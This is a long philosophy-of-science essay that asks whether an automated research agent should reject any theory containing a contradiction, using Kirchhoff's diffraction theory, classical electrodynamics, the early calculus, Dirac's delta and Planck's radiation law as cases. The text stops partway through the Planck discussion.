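# Should automated scientists tolerate inconsistent theories?

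## What counts as a contradiction in science, and what it would mean to reject one

Scientists usually treat a contradiction in a theory as a fault to repair. Statements that contradict one another cannot all be true, and in classical logic, the standard system of deductive rules, any conclusion follows from them. Yet people have obtained correct and lasting results from assumptions that seemed to contradict one another, as in the early calculus and Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. Philosophers have debated these cases for decades, and the debate now matters in practice because AI systems do some research work. A research agent is an AI system that forms hypotheses, runs analyses or experiments and reports conclusions with little human direction, and its builders have to decide what it does when its working assumptions clash. The simplest policy is to throw out any theory that contains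 a contradiction. Whether that would make science worse depends first on what counts as a contradiction and what it means to throw out a theory.

### Three kinds of conflict

An internal contradiction is a set of assumptions that are used together and imply both a statement and its denial. Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies is an example. Suppose that heavier bodies fall faster, that two stones tied together weigh more than either alone, and that a slow stone tied to a fast one holds it back. Then a heavy stone tied to a light one must fall both faster and slower than the heavy stone alone.

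A conflict between two theories differs from a contradiction within one. The two theories cannot both be true, but each may be consistent by itself. For example, physicists treat a liquid as a continuous substance for some purposes and as a huge collection of randomly moving particles for others, but no liquid is both.

Finally, an anomaly is an observation that contradicts a theory's prediction. In 1886 the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy studied how light diffracts, or spreads, as it passes the edge of a razor. He found that the light diffracted at large angles varied with the material and sharpness of the edge, which contradicted Augustin Fresnel's accepted theory (Darrigol 2012, *Poincaré's Light*).

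In the traditional view, as Bartolo Alegre (2020) describes it in *Inconsistency in Empirical Sciences*, a theory that contradicts the data is false, and at least one of two theories that contradict each other is false. An internally contradictory theory is judged more harshly, as useless, because it entails everything. That judgment is the basis for the policy of rejecting such theories.

### The strict rule and its justification

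The strict rule requires rejecting a theory as soon as anyone derives both a statement and its denial from the theory's assumptions. A strict agent is a research agent that follows this rule. Only internal contradictions trigger the rule, so a strict agent could work with two rival theories side by side or keep a theory despite a dozen anomalies.

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against tolerating contradictions in *Was ist Dialektik?* (1940). He argued that criticism consists in pointing out a contradiction, either within the theory, between the theory and another one that the critic wants to keep, or between the theory and statements of fact. In his view, contradictions drive progress only because people refuse to put up with them. Someone willing to tolerate them can answer every criticism with "why not?" and then has no reason to change anything.

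Popper's other argument is explosion, the rule of classical logic that every statement follows from a contradiction. The derivation takes four lines:

1. P.
2. Not P.
3. P or Q.
4. Therefore Q.

Line 3 follows from line 1, since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, because at least one of P and Q holds and P does not. Q can be any statement, so the same four lines can prove both "the Moon is hollow" and "the Moon is not hollow". A theory containing a contradiction therefore predicts every possible observation and its opposite, so no experiment can provide evidence for or against it.

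Both arguments support something weaker than the strict rule. The argument from criticism requires that a contradiction be a reason to change a theory, but not that the change come by any particular time. Popper himself wrote in a footnote that there was considerable value in holding on to a theory for as long as possible, because people who gave theories up too early would never find out what was in them. Explosion is a fact about what follows from a set of assumptions, and people do not infer everything that follows. The philosopher of science Vickers points out in *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science* that deriving an arbitrary Q means first deriving an explicit contradiction. Scientists who reach one stop, conclude that something has led them astray, and go back to claims they trust more.

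That reply is weaker for a reasoner that draws consequences mechanically. A proof checker, such as Lean, is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. It would accept the four lines above for any Q, so an agent that gave it contradictory axioms could get a valid proof of a false statement. Some logicians would change the logic instead. In a paraconsistent logic, explosion fails, so a theory can contain a contradiction without implying every other statement.

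The rule applies only to contradictions that someone has found, because there is no general test for consistency. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every finite set of statements in the standard logic of mathematics, whether the set is consistent. Kurt Gödel had shown five years earlier that a consistent theory rich enough to include ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A program can derive a theory's consequences one after another, and it will eventually reach a contradiction if there is one. If it has found none after a year, either the theory is consistent or the search was too short, and the program has no general way to determine which. Two strict agents might therefore reach different verdicts on the same theory because one of them searched longer. Scientific theories also rarely come as lists of axioms; the philosopher Otto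 Neurath, whom Bartolo Alegre discusses, objected that scientists' actual statements contain too many imprecise terms for that.

### Believing, using and pursuing a theory

"Reject" is as loose a word as "contradiction", since rejecting a theory can mean refusing to believe it, to use it or to pursue it. To believe a theory is to hold it true. To use it is to calculate with it, as an engineer can do with Newton's mechanics while knowing that relativity has replaced it. To pursue it is to spend time developing and testing it, in the hope that it or a successor will one day deserve belief.

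The case against believing a contradictory theory is nearly conclusive, because its assumptions cannot all be true, though a few philosophers, most famously Graham Priest, hold that some contradictions are true. That case doesn't settle whether scientists may use such a theory. Kevin Davey, one of the philosophers Bartolo Alegre surveys, compares a physicist's two models of a liquid to two reports of a boy's height, 5 feet from his mother and 5.01 feet from a very careful doctor. Nobody says the mother and the doctor contradict each other, because each figure is good enough for its purpose. The comparison fits a conflict between two theories better than a contradiction within one, where the clashing assumptions enter the same calculation.

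For pursuit, the most useful idea in that literature is Joel Smith's distinction between a theory, which includes all its logical consequences, and a proposal, which is only a collection of statements. On this account, a scientist with a contradictory proposal does not accept everything that follows from it, but identifies the parts that the evidence supports and uses them to sketch a consistent replacement. Newton da Costa and Steven French object that logic then cannot account at all for some of the most important developments in science. The objection has some force, because nobody has turned the advice to use the parts that the evidence supports into a method for determining which inferences are safe.

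In its strongest form, the strict rule requires the agent to stop believing an inconsistent theory, calculating with it and developing it. A milder rule that barred only belief would be much easier to defend and would disrupt much less. The dispute about tolerance is mostly about whether the agent may keep calculating with such a theory and developing it.

### Kirchhoff's diffraction theory

Gustav Kirchhoff's 1882 theory of diffraction is a clean case of a contradiction in assumptions that people went on using. Light of a single colour spreads from a point source and meets a flat screen with a hole in it. How bright is it at some point on the far side? Kirchhoff described the light by a wave amplitude U, whose square gives the brightness. A mathematical theorem gives U at any point inside a closed surface, provided one knows two things everywhere on the surface: U itself, and how fast U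 changes in the direction perpendicular to the surface (its slope, for short). Kirchhoff drew a surface that ran across the hole, along the back of the screen and round part of an enormous sphere. Nobody knew the values of U there, so he assumed them. Vickers lists five ingredients:

1. The light in the hole is just as it would be if the screen were not there.
2. The source sends out spherical waves of a single wavelength.
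3. The theorem just described, which now bears the names of Hermann von Helmholtz and Kirchhoff, holds.
4. Immediately behind the screen, both U and its slope are zero.
5. The distant sphere contributes nothing.

With these assumptions only the hole is left to count, and the amplitude at the point P comes out as

U(P) = −(iA/2λ) ∫ [exp(ik(r + s)) / (rs)] [cos(n, r) − cos(n, s)] dS

A is the strength of the source, λ is the wavelength and k = 2π/λ. The distance from the source to a spot in the hole is r, the distance from that spot to P is s, and the cosines account for the angles between these two lines and the perpendicular n. The integral adds up the contributions of all the spots in the hole. Opticians still use the formula. Saatsi and Vickers (2011), in *Miraculous Success?*, call it supremely accurate in typical conditions, meaning that the hole is several wavelengths wide and the source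 and P are both several wavelengths away from it.

The contradiction appears when P moves up to the screen. The formula does not give the undisturbed wave of assumption 1 at a point in the hole, or the zero of assumption 4 at a point just behind the screen. Vickers dates this objection to Henri Poincaré's 1892 lectures on light. Darrigol finds the incompatibility already in Poincaré's lectures of 1887–88, where Poincaré derived the same formula without having read Kirchhoff's paper.

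Kirchhoff's theory is inconsistent because he specified both U and its slope on the boundary, when a wave equation of this type needs only one. Heinrich Weber had proved in 1869 that if both are zero on any finite patch of a surface, the wave must be zero throughout the connected region where the equation holds. Assumption 4 therefore implies that there is no light anywhere beyond the screen, while assumption 1 puts light in the hole. Kirchhoff published thirteen years after Weber, but according to Darrigol neither he nor Poincaré knew of the theorem. A strict agent that had read Weber could have rejected Kirchhoff's theory on the day it appeared, but without the theorem it might have used the theory for years, unaware of the inconsistency.

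Poincaré did not reject Kirchhoff's theory because of the contradiction. He asked how large the discrepancy was and showed that it becomes negligible when the hole is much wider than the wavelength and P is neither close to the rim nor deep in the shadow of the screen. Away from the boundary the formula solves the wave equation exactly, and under those conditions it also comes close to Kirchhoff's assumed values at the boundary. Studying the contradiction therefore showed where the formula could be trusted. It also helped with an anomaly in Gouy's razor experiments. Their large angles put them outside the range where the neglected quantities are small, so Poincaré was not surprised that they disagreed with the theory.

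Others removed the contradiction by keeping only half of assumption 4, either the zero amplitude or the zero slope. These choices give two consistent theories, named after Lord Rayleigh and Arnold Sommerfeld, and Kirchhoff's amplitude is the average of theirs. Saatsi and Vickers report that in many circumstances Kirchhoff's theory predicts better than either of them. Mielenz notes that close to the hole, neither Kirchhoff's integral nor the Rayleigh–Sommerfeld integrals correctly describe the flow of energy across the aperture. In 1966 E. W. Marchand and Emil Wolf derived Kirchhoff's formula exactly from a consistent set of assumptions by adding light scattered from the edges of the hole.

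Kirchhoff's contradiction can't be dismissed as a technicality in assumptions that were approximately true. Saatsi and Vickers compare assumption 1 with what Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, give for a long narrow slit. For light polarised along the slit, the amplitude rises and falls markedly across the opening, where Kirchhoff had assumed it was flat. His predictions were still accurate because this error is close to a sine wave with a period of one wavelength, and errors of that shape barely affect the diffraction pattern, which Kirchhoff could not have known. His success was good evidence that the formula was safe to use, but poor evidence that its premises were true. The falsity of the premises was also a separate fault from their inconsistency, since a consistent theory could have had false premises too.

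The example also shows that the strict rule is incomplete. A contradiction shows that at least one statement in a set is false, but not which one. Ingredient 3 is a mathematical theorem, and no discovery about screens could be a reason to give it up. So "reject the theory" can only mean "stop using this combination of statements", and someone still has to decide which statements belong in the combination.

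### Which assumptions belong to the theory

Kirchhoff's theory makes only a few assumptions, and nobody disputes what they are. But philosophers could not agree on which assumptions make up classical electrodynamics, the nineteenth-century theory of charges and fields that engineers use every day, so they could not agree on whether it is consistent.

The theory joins Maxwell's equations, which relate electric and magnetic fields to the charges that produce them, to the Lorentz force equation, which gives the force on a charge q moving at velocity v through those fields:

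F = qE + (q/c) v × B

Mathias Frisch argued in 2004 that classical electrodynamics contradicts itself. When an outside field accelerates an electron, Maxwell's equations imply that the electron radiates energy. But the Lorentz equation and Newton's law of motion imply that the electron gains exactly as much kinetic energy as the field supplies. This leaves no source for the radiated energy, which violates conservation of energy, one of the theory's assumptions.

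Whether Frisch's derivation produces a contradiction depends on which fields E and B include. Frisch included only the external fields. Gordon Belot and F. A. Muller replied that the electron also produces a field, which acts back on it, and that the derivation fails when the equation uses the total field. In a retrospective review, *The slaying of the iMongers*, Muller (2014) holds that Frisch's version makes no physical sense, since a charge cannot respond to only part of a field. When textbook authors set the self-force to zero, they mean that it is too small to matter, so no contradiction follows.

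Vickers thinks each side was partly right. There are good reasons to believe the equation with the total field, but it is so hard to work with that physicists are still studying it. They calculate with the equation that has only the outside field, which he puts at the centre of 99% of the relevant literature. Belot accepted that physicists treat this equation as standard, but denied that Frisch's set of equations should be called a theory, precisely because it was inconsistent. On that usage, no theory could be inconsistent, so the strict rule could never apply.

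Muller's appeal to approximation, which replaces "equal" with "approximately equal", does remove the contradiction, but Vickers objects that scientists do not reason that way. They leave the equals signs in place and draw inferences as if the equations were true. If Kirchhoff's assumptions are changed in the same way, "approximately" is too vague for anyone to tell whether the new set is consistent. An agent would find a contradiction in the equations of an electrodynamics textbook if it took them literally but not if it read them as Muller does, and the strict rule does not specify which reading to use.

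According to Muller, Frisch conceded in 2008 that the inconsistency mattered less than he had thought, and limited his claim to certain models of accelerating charges. In 2013 Lena Zuchowski pointed to a proof by Michael Kiessling that charges spread over a small volume can accelerate in a way consistent with energy conservation. Muller thinks this refutes Frisch's weaker claim too. Muller was a party to the dispute, but his side seems to have the stronger case on the equation with the total field. This doesn't change the status of the equation that physicists mostly use for calculations.

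Bohr's atom raises the same difficulty, since philosophers disagree on whether its clash with electrodynamics lies inside Bohr's theory or between two theories. Vickers proposes dropping the question and letting people use "Bohr's theory" or "classical electrodynamics" for whatever set of statements they like. He would instead identify the statements that conflict and ask what they were used for, how scientists reasoned with them, and who was committed to them and in what way. Scientists need to respond urgently to a conflict among statements their whole community believes, but may not need to do anything about one among idealisations, such as a screen with no thickness.

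Vickers's 2013 book, *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, applies the method to eight cases and finds few contradictions. In a review with the same title, Bangu (2014) counts only two clear ones and endorses the two tests behind the count: that the conflicting statements form a historically meaningful group, and that major scientists were actually committed to them. Muller welcomes the results but not the method. He argues that confusion about the word "theory" is a reason to use it carefully, not to drop it, just as philosophers do not give up the word "truth" because people misunderstand it. He is probably right that the word can stay, but Vickers's questions have an advantage over the strict rule for someone writing instructions for a research agent. The agent can list the statements that conflict, and mark which it believes and which it only calculates with, without first deciding where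 one theory stops and the next begins.

The strict rule, in its full form, forbids scientists to use contradictory theories as well as to believe them. The short list of surviving cases therefore doesn't settle the question in favour of strictness, even if it shows that scientists hardly ever believed such theories. Nobody believed in Kirchhoff's infinitely thin and perfectly opaque screen, but people still calculated with all five of his assumptions.

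## The early calculus

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed calculus separately in the later seventeenth century. Its basic calculation seems to need a number that both is and is not zero, yet physicists relied on it for well over a hundred years before anyone gave it foundations that satisfied mathematicians.

The calculation finds how fast one quantity changes with another. Take x², the area of a square with side x, and let the side grow by a tiny increment, which Newton wrote as o. The area grows by

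(x + o)² − x² = 2xo + o²

Dividing by o gives the growth in area per unit of growth in the side:

(2xo + o²)/o = 2x + o

Dropping the o leaves 2x, which is the correct derivative of x², or in Newton's language its fluxion. But dividing by o makes sense only if o is not zero, and 2x + o equals 2x only if o is zero. Mathematicians described such increments as infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number but still not zero. Calling o an infinitesimal does not solve the problem, because 2x + o still differs from 2x if o is not zero.

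### Berkeley's objection

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Analyst* (1734). He began with a lemma that if someone derives results from an assumption and later assumes the contrary, they must give up everything they derived from the first assumption. He then went through the calculation for xⁿ. Up to the division, the mathematician assumes that o is something, and could not take a single step without that assumption. The mathematician then assumes that o is nothing in order to remove the leftover terms. By the lemma, the mathematician should now give up the quotient too, but keeps it.

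Berkeley let people change an assumption as long as they started the reasoning again from the beginning. But if o is zero from the start, the square does not grow and there is nothing to divide. He thought the whole trick was to change the assumption just after the division instead of just before it.

Berkeley accepted the results of the calculus but objected to their proof. "I have no Controversy about your Conclusions", he wrote, and he credited the method with letting modern mathematicians far outdo the ancients. But he denied that true conclusions proved the principles, since a true conclusion can follow from false premises. Berkeley argued that anyone who trusted the method because it worked was relying on induction instead of demonstration. This was a serious charge against a geometer, but it is much milder against a physicist, who relies on induction every day.

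Berkeley also tried to explain why the answers came out right. One of his examples was the tangent to the parabola y² = px. The subtangent is the distance along the axis from the point directly below the point of contact to the place where the tangent crosses the axis. The calculus gives it as y dx/dy, where dx and dy are small increments along the curve. Berkeley found two errors in this:

- The formula treats the curve as straight between the two points, so its divisor is too small. The right divisor is dy + z, where z is the gap between the curve and the tangent.
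- The rule for finding dy, 2y dy = p dx, leaves out a term (dy)², so it makes dy too large by (dy)²/2y.

Berkeley proved that z is exactly (dy)²/2y, so the errors cancel. If p = 4 and y rises by 1 from the point x = 1, y = 2, then x rises by 1.25. The tangent is then at 3.25 and the curve at 3, so z is 0.25, which equals (dy)²/2y. The faulty rule gives dy as 1.25 instead of 1, and the subtangent is 2 × 1.25/1.25 = 2, which is correct. The increment in this example is not small, and he remarked that it could as well be a yard long.

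Like Poincaré with Kirchhoff's formula, Berkeley learned something by measuring the error instead of stopping at the contradiction. But to prove that the errors cancelled, he used a proposition about tangents from the ancient Greek geometer Apollonius, so he needed another source for the right answer.

### Chunk and permeate

In 2004 Bryson Brown and Graham Priest proposed a way to describe such reasoning without letting it explode. In Brown and Priest's *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, the reasoner keeps conflicting assumptions in separate consistent groups, or chunks, and lets only specified results pass between them. For x² it works like this:

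1. The source chunk contains ordinary algebra, the assumption that o is not zero, and the definition of the derivative, D(f) = [f(x + o) − f(x)]/o.
2. Working inside the source chunk gives D(x²) = 2x + o.
3. Only equations that give a derivative, with no division by o left in them, may cross to the target chunk. D(x²) = 2x + o may cross, but the assumption that o is not zero has to stay behind.
4. The target chunk contains ordinary algebra and the assumption that o is zero. Together with the imported equation, this gives D(x²) = 2x.

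Explosion requires a statement and its denial to be available together. Here "o is not zero" stays in the source, "o is zero" stays in the target, and nothing passes from the target back to the source. Without the partition, the two statements could be combined. Since o is not zero, it has a reciprocal, and o × (1/o) = 1. Since o is zero, o × (1/o) = 0. Therefore 1 = 0, and multiplying both sides by any number shows that every number equals zero.

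Berkeley would have objected to the third step, which keeps a result after dropping the assumption used to derive it. Chunk and permeate in effect specifies which exceptions to his lemma are allowed.

Bergstra and Bethke (2014), in *Note on paraconsistency and reasoning about fractions*, define the general method exactly. Divide the assumptions into chunks that are each consistent, specify for every pair of chunks which sentences may pass from one to the other, and name one chunk as the output. Then draw every classical consequence within each chunk, pass on the permitted ones, and repeat. With one source S and one target T, a single pass is enough, and the conclusions are

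Cn( T ∪ (Cn(S) ∩ ρ) )

where Cn means everything that follows by classical logic and ρ is the set of sentences that may cross. Their own example comes from school arithmetic. Adding ½ and ½ gives 2/2 by one rule and 4/4 by another. These fractions are equal, so they should have the same numerator, but 2 is not 4. Bergstra and Bethke put the rules about numerators and denominators in the source and do not let them cross.

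Even if S and T are each consistent, a statement imported from S can contradict T, as "o is not zero" would if it were on the list. Brown and Priest therefore prove results about preserving the consistency of each chunk. For fractions, Bergstra and Bethke rule out such a contradiction by giving a model, a structure in which the target's assumptions and all the imports are true together. A similar model for x² uses the ordinary numbers, with o equal to 0 and D as the derivative that textbooks now define. This check is easy today, but it relies on a consistent account of the derivative, which readers of the early calculus lacked.

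The method does not specify who chooses the chunks or the sentences that may pass between them. Nugraha, McKubre-Jordens and Diener (2020), in *Naïve Infinitesimal Analysis*, use it to combine the axioms of the ordinary numbers with those of a system that has infinitesimals. They note that one could use two or more chunks, and they chose their particular pair because it led them to an interesting new number system. Friend and Martínez-Ordaz (2018), in *Keeping Globally Inconsistent Scientific Theories Locally Consistent*, add diagrams to guide the choice, but concede that their procedure is "not completely effective" and that two different reconstructions may do equally well. In the calculus, people knew which steps were safe largely because they already knew some of the answers. Chunk and permeate is therefore better for describing reasoning that succeeded than for predicting what will succeed.

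Heyninck, Verdée and Heeffer (2017), in *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, also find conceptual and technical faults in Brown and Priest's treatment. In their alternative, a formula may cross between chunks on the assumption that doing so preserves consistency. This condition replaces a fixed list of permitted formulas and is closer to what a cautious mathematician does. But there is no general test for consistency, so a crossing may have to remain provisional.

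The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* raises another objection. Anyone who believes a conclusion because of some premises should believe all those premises equally, so someone should eventually find a proof that uses them together. On this view, chunk and permeate is a way to discover results, not to justify them. The objection seems right for pure mathematics, but it is less damaging in physics, where measurements can support a formula however it was derived. *Chunk and permeate II* applies the method to Bohr's atom.

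Paraconsistent logics can instead leave the assumptions together and change the rules of inference. Some add a third truth value, "both true and false". Others, the relevant logics, require a conclusion to have some connection with its premises. Using such a logic does not commit anyone to Priest's view that some contradictions are true. But blocking explosion is not enough to rescue the calculus, because the derivation of 1 = 0 used only algebra and substitution. Heyninck and colleagues show that one reconstruction of the early calculus with a weakened "not" still makes every statement provable. Brown and Priest keep classical logic within each chunk and restrict which premises can be combined.

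### What Newton and Leibniz believed

Vickers doubts that the early calculus contained much inconsistency to tolerate. According to Bangu, Vickers separates the procedure from its justification. The procedure is a set of instructions to expand, subtract, divide by o, and delete whatever still contains o. Vickers counts such an algorithm as consistent if it gives no wrong results and never gives different outputs for the same input. He holds that the early calculus met both conditions.

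The justification was inconsistent only if somebody believed its contradictory premises. Newton had a different justification, very close to the modern one, which he left unpublished for many years. Leibniz denied, especially in private letters, that he was committed to the existence of infinitesimals, and Vickers suggests that he treated them as useful fictions. The most likely believer was Johann Bernoulli, who cared about solving problems in physics and gave almost no attention to foundations. Newman (2014) remarks in *Eliminating inconsistency in science* that one such person does not make a whole theory inconsistent. Newman criticises Vickers for relying on secondary sources about Bohr and Newtonian cosmology, but praises his first-hand historical work on the calculus.

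Vickers has a good case about belief, but it does less to settle whether people were entitled to use the procedure. Someone who followed the instructions without knowing Newton's justification had little reason to trust the output except that earlier outputs had been right. Berkeley complained of this induction, which is only as strong as the procedure's record of correct results.

### Cauchy's theorem and Abel's counterexample

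The early calculus had an excellent record on tangents to the curves that Newton and Leibniz studied, but a worse one on infinite sums. In 1703 the Italian mathematician Guido Grandi discussed the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. Pairing the terms from the start gives 0, while pairing them after the first 1 gives 1. Setting x = 1 in the formula 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − … gives ½. Getting three outputs from one input violates Vickers's conditions, though he could fairly reply that such sums were not part of the algorithm for tangents.

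A more serious error appeared in 1821 in the *Cours d'analyse*, a textbook by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who did more than almost anyone to make the calculus rigorous. Cauchy stated that if the terms of a series are continuous near a value where the series converges, the sum is continuous there too. (Roughly, a function is continuous if its graph has no jumps.) In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel remarked that the theorem "suffers exceptions", and he gave this one:

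sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is a smooth wave, but the sum equals x/2 for all x between −π and π, and it drops from π/2 to −π/2 as x passes π. Anyone who accepted both Cauchy's theorem and this sum could derive that the function was both continuous and not continuous at π, which is an internal contradiction by the definition used here.

Cauchy was "curiously silent" about the theorem for several decades, as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) puts it. In 1853 he published a new version, requiring that the sum of the terms between any two infinitely large positions always become infinitely small. *Who Gave you the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?* (2011) describes how he tested a series like Abel's at the point x = 1/n, which approaches the jump as n grows. The sum of the remaining terms does not shrink to zero there. Similarly, in Abel's series, at a distance of 1/n from π,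 the terms after the nth still add up to about 0.62 however large n becomes. The series therefore fails the new condition and is no longer an exception to the theorem. Modern textbooks instead require uniform convergence, meaning that a single n must bring the sum of the remaining terms below a given size for every x at once.

Historians disagree about what went wrong in 1821. The logician Abraham Robinson thought that Cauchy originally required convergence only at ordinary values of x, which makes the theorem false. On his reading, described in *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), the 1853 version also required convergence at points infinitely close to those values, which makes it true. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) discusses the long-standing debate about whether Cauchy changed his condition in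 1853 or only clarified it. Either way, the problem came from an unclear condition on convergence, not from treating o as both something and nothing. Vickers's claim that the calculus never gave wrong results holds for the procedure Berkeley attacked, but not for the looser analysis that grew out of it.

Refusing to tolerate inconsistency would have helped with Cauchy's theorem. Mathematicians were right to stop relying on the unrestricted version once Abel had published his example, and their search for the missing condition led to uniform convergence, a basic tool of analysis ever since. But they would have been wrong to stop summing series like Abel's until 1853, because Joseph Fourier's theory of heat, published in 1822, depended on them.

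### Limits and Robinson's infinitesimals

According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), Berkeley's criticism helped prompt Colin Maclaurin and others to work on firmer foundations. Limits later provided a lasting foundation. Cauchy made them central in 1821, and Karl Weierstrass put them in their present form around 1860. The derivative of x² is 2x because, for any tolerance ε above zero, there is a positive distance δ such that the quotient [(x + o)² − x²]/o lies within ε of 2x whenever o is nonzero and smaller in size than δ. The quotient differs from 2x by exactly o, so δ = ε works. Since o is nonzero throughout this proof, Berkeley's lemma does not apply to it.

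Infinitesimals remained in use. Cauchy himself used them more and more from about 1821, and Nugraha and colleagues note that physicists still use them informally. In 1961 Robinson made them rigorous by building a consistent number system, the hyperreals, that contains the ordinary numbers together with infinitesimals and obeys the same basic algebra. In his system o is an infinitesimal and never zero, the quotient is 2x + o, and the derivative is the quotient's "standard part", the ordinary number infinitely close to it, so dropping the o is a kind of rounding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a close parallel with chunk and permeate, since Robinson takes the standard part at the step where Brown and Priest move to a chunk in which infinitesimals are zero.

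Leibniz published his calculus in 1684, so its users worked for nearly 180 years without Weierstrass's definition and for 277 years without a consistent theory of the infinitesimals themselves.

### Dirac's delta function

Something similar happened in twentieth-century physics, only faster. In his 1930 textbook on quantum mechanics, Paul Dirac used a function δ(x) that is zero everywhere except at x = 0 and has an area of exactly 1 under its graph. In the standard theory of integration, a function that is zero except at a single point has no area under it, so the area would have to be both 1 and 0. Dirac wanted δ because it picks out a single value of another function:

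∫ f(x) δ(x) dx = f(0)

*Chunk and permeate III* (Benham, Mortensen and Priest, 2014) reconstructs Dirac's reasoning with two chunks. In a simple case, δ in the source chunk is a spike of height 1/a between 0 and a, where a is not zero. For f(x) = 3 + x², the integral of δ(x)f(x) is then 3 + a²/3. When that result is passed to the target chunk, where a is zero, it becomes 3, which is f(0). *Cauchy's continuum* (2011) points out that Cauchy had defined such functions with infinitesimals in 1827, before Dirac.

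Laurent Schwartz removed the contradiction in the late 1940s with his theory of distributions, which treats δ as a rule that assigns to each suitable function f the number f(0), rather than as a function of x. Mortensen, who disagrees with Brown and Priest about what their method achieves, takes this history as evidence for his side. He argues that mathematicians kept looking for a consistent theory, and accepted a more complicated one when they found it, because the earlier reasoning was a useful heuristic and not a proof. He is probably right about the mathematicians, but physicists had been getting correct results from δ for nearly twenty years by then.

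### A strict agent in 1700

A strict agent reading about the calculus in 1700 would have quickly rejected it. Readers of the standard textbook, published by Guillaume de l'Hôpital in 1696, had to accept that x + dx = x when dx was infinitesimal, which implies that dx = 0. They also had to divide by dx, which requires that dx not be zero. The agent would not have needed to find this problem itself, because the Dutch mathematician Bernard Nieuwentijt had attacked Leibniz's infinitesimals in print in the 1690s.

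Under the full strict rule, the agent could then have neither calculated with infinitesimals nor developed the theory. It would have returned to the methods of Archimedes and Apollonius, which were sound but needed a new construction for almost every curve. How much it lost would have depended on how soon it found a replacement. For x² it would have needed only to notice that the quotient differs from 2x by exactly o, and Newton's unpublished justification shows that the idea of a limit was within reach. A general theory would have been much harder to find. Mathematicians learned what their definitions had to rule out from examples such as Abel's series, and those examples came from a century of using the calculus.

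A rule that forbade only believing the inconsistent theory would hardly have hindered the agent. It could have treated infinitesimals as fictions, as Leibniz apparently did, and tested the results by other means. For example, it could have compared the tangent to a parabola with Apollonius's, or put x = 3 and o = 0.001 into the quotient and got 6.001. Grandi's series would have failed a similar test in 1703, giving the agent good reason to distrust its infinite sums while it continued to draw tangents.

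## Planck's radiation law and Bohr's atom

Unlike the early users of the calculus, who had no consistent theory that could do the same work, physicists in 1900 had a theory of light and matter that they took to be consistent. But it gave the wrong answer for the radiation inside a hot oven. Over the next twenty-five years, they kept using the old theory but added assumptions that it ruled out in order to explain that radiation and then the light from hydrogen.

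### Planck's derivation

A closed oven at a steady temperature fills with radiation, and the mix of frequencies depends only on the temperature, whatever the walls are made of. Physicists call it black-body radiation. They wanted a formula for u, the energy per unit volume at each frequency f. Thermodynamics, statistical mechanics and classical electrodynamics together lead to the Rayleigh–Jeans law:

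u = 8πf²kT/c³

T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and c is the speed of light. The law works at low frequencies, but u keeps growing as f rises, while the measured values fall towards zero. This conflict with measurement was an anomaly rather than an internal contradiction.

Max Planck presented a derivation of a better law to the German Physical Society on 14 December 1900, the occasion on which, according to Klein (1961), in *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory*, energy quanta first appeared in physics. Planck imagined that the oven contained many electric resonators, charges that vibrate at a fixed frequency and exchange energy with the radiation. Norton (1987), in *The Logical Inconsistency of the Old Quantum Theory of Black Body Radiation*, sets out the reasoning in a form that Hendrik Lorentz and others used about ten years later:

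1. Classical electrodynamics relates the radiation to the average energy U of a resonator with the same frequency: u = (8πf²/c³)U. Planck had proved this resonator formula earlier, assuming that a resonator's energy can vary continuously.
2. A resonator can have only the energies 0, q, 2q, 3q and so on. Statistical mechanics makes the probability of the energy iq proportional to exp(−iq/kT), and the average works out as U = q/(exp(q/kT) − 1).
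3. In 1894 Wilhelm Wien had derived from classical physics that u must equal f³ multiplied by some function of f/T. The results so far satisfy this condition only if q is proportional to f, so q = hf. Experiments fix the value of h, now known as Planck's constant.
4. Therefore u = (8πhf³/c³) × 1/(exp(hf/kT) − 1), which is Planck's law.

The size of the steps explains why the energy falls off at high frequencies. If q is much smaller than kT, the average energy is almost exactly kT, as in classical physics. If q is ten times kT, a resonator rarely gains even one step of energy, and its average energy is about kT/2,200.

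Planck's derivation combines a resonator formula from classical electrodynamics with an average energy U calculated using energy steps of size q. The proof of the resonator formula requires continuous energies (q = 0), but the average energy in Planck's law requires q > 0. Someone who took all the assumptions literally could also set q to zero, get U = kT, and derive the Rayleigh–Jeans law from the same premises.

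Historians disagree about how Planck saw this. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck thought the whole analysis was classical. Nauenberg (2016) finds that Planck took the discrete energies directly from an 1877 paper by Ludwig Boltzmann. Klein recounts in *Thermodynamics and Quanta in Planck's Work* that Planck later tried to reconcile the quantum with classical electrodynamics.

Albert Einstein saw the difficulty clearly. In 1905 he concluded that classical electrodynamics could hold only for averages over time, and soon afterwards he noted that the resonator formula strictly had to be a separate assumption. Assuming the formula removes the contradiction, because only its proof implies that energies are continuous. But it also leaves the formula with less support, and Einstein could not treat every classical result this way. His 1916 derivation of Planck's law still used Wien's result without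 a non-classical proof.

Most physicists were less careful in principle. According to Norton, they felt free to pick results from classical electrodynamics and regarded the inconsistency as an inconvenience that somebody would eventually remove. In practice, though, they were just as careful. They followed an unwritten rule, using the resonator formula and Wien's result in quantum calculations but never the claim that a resonator's energy is continuous.

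### A consistent route to the same law

Norton went on to show that the contradiction had been unnecessary. Physicists had put all of classical electrodynamics into their theory when they needed only a few properties of radiation. He replaced it with a short list:

- Radiation has no rest mass.
- It comes in different frequencies, which can mix and separate reversibly without any cost in energy.
- For a beam of a single frequency, all observers agree on the ratio of energy to frequency, E/f, however fast they are moving relative to one another.
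- Its energy comes in equal steps, and each permitted energy is equally probable before anyone takes the temperature into account.
- If the steps had zero size, it would be classical radiation.

A parallel list describes the resonators. Neither list says that energies are continuous.

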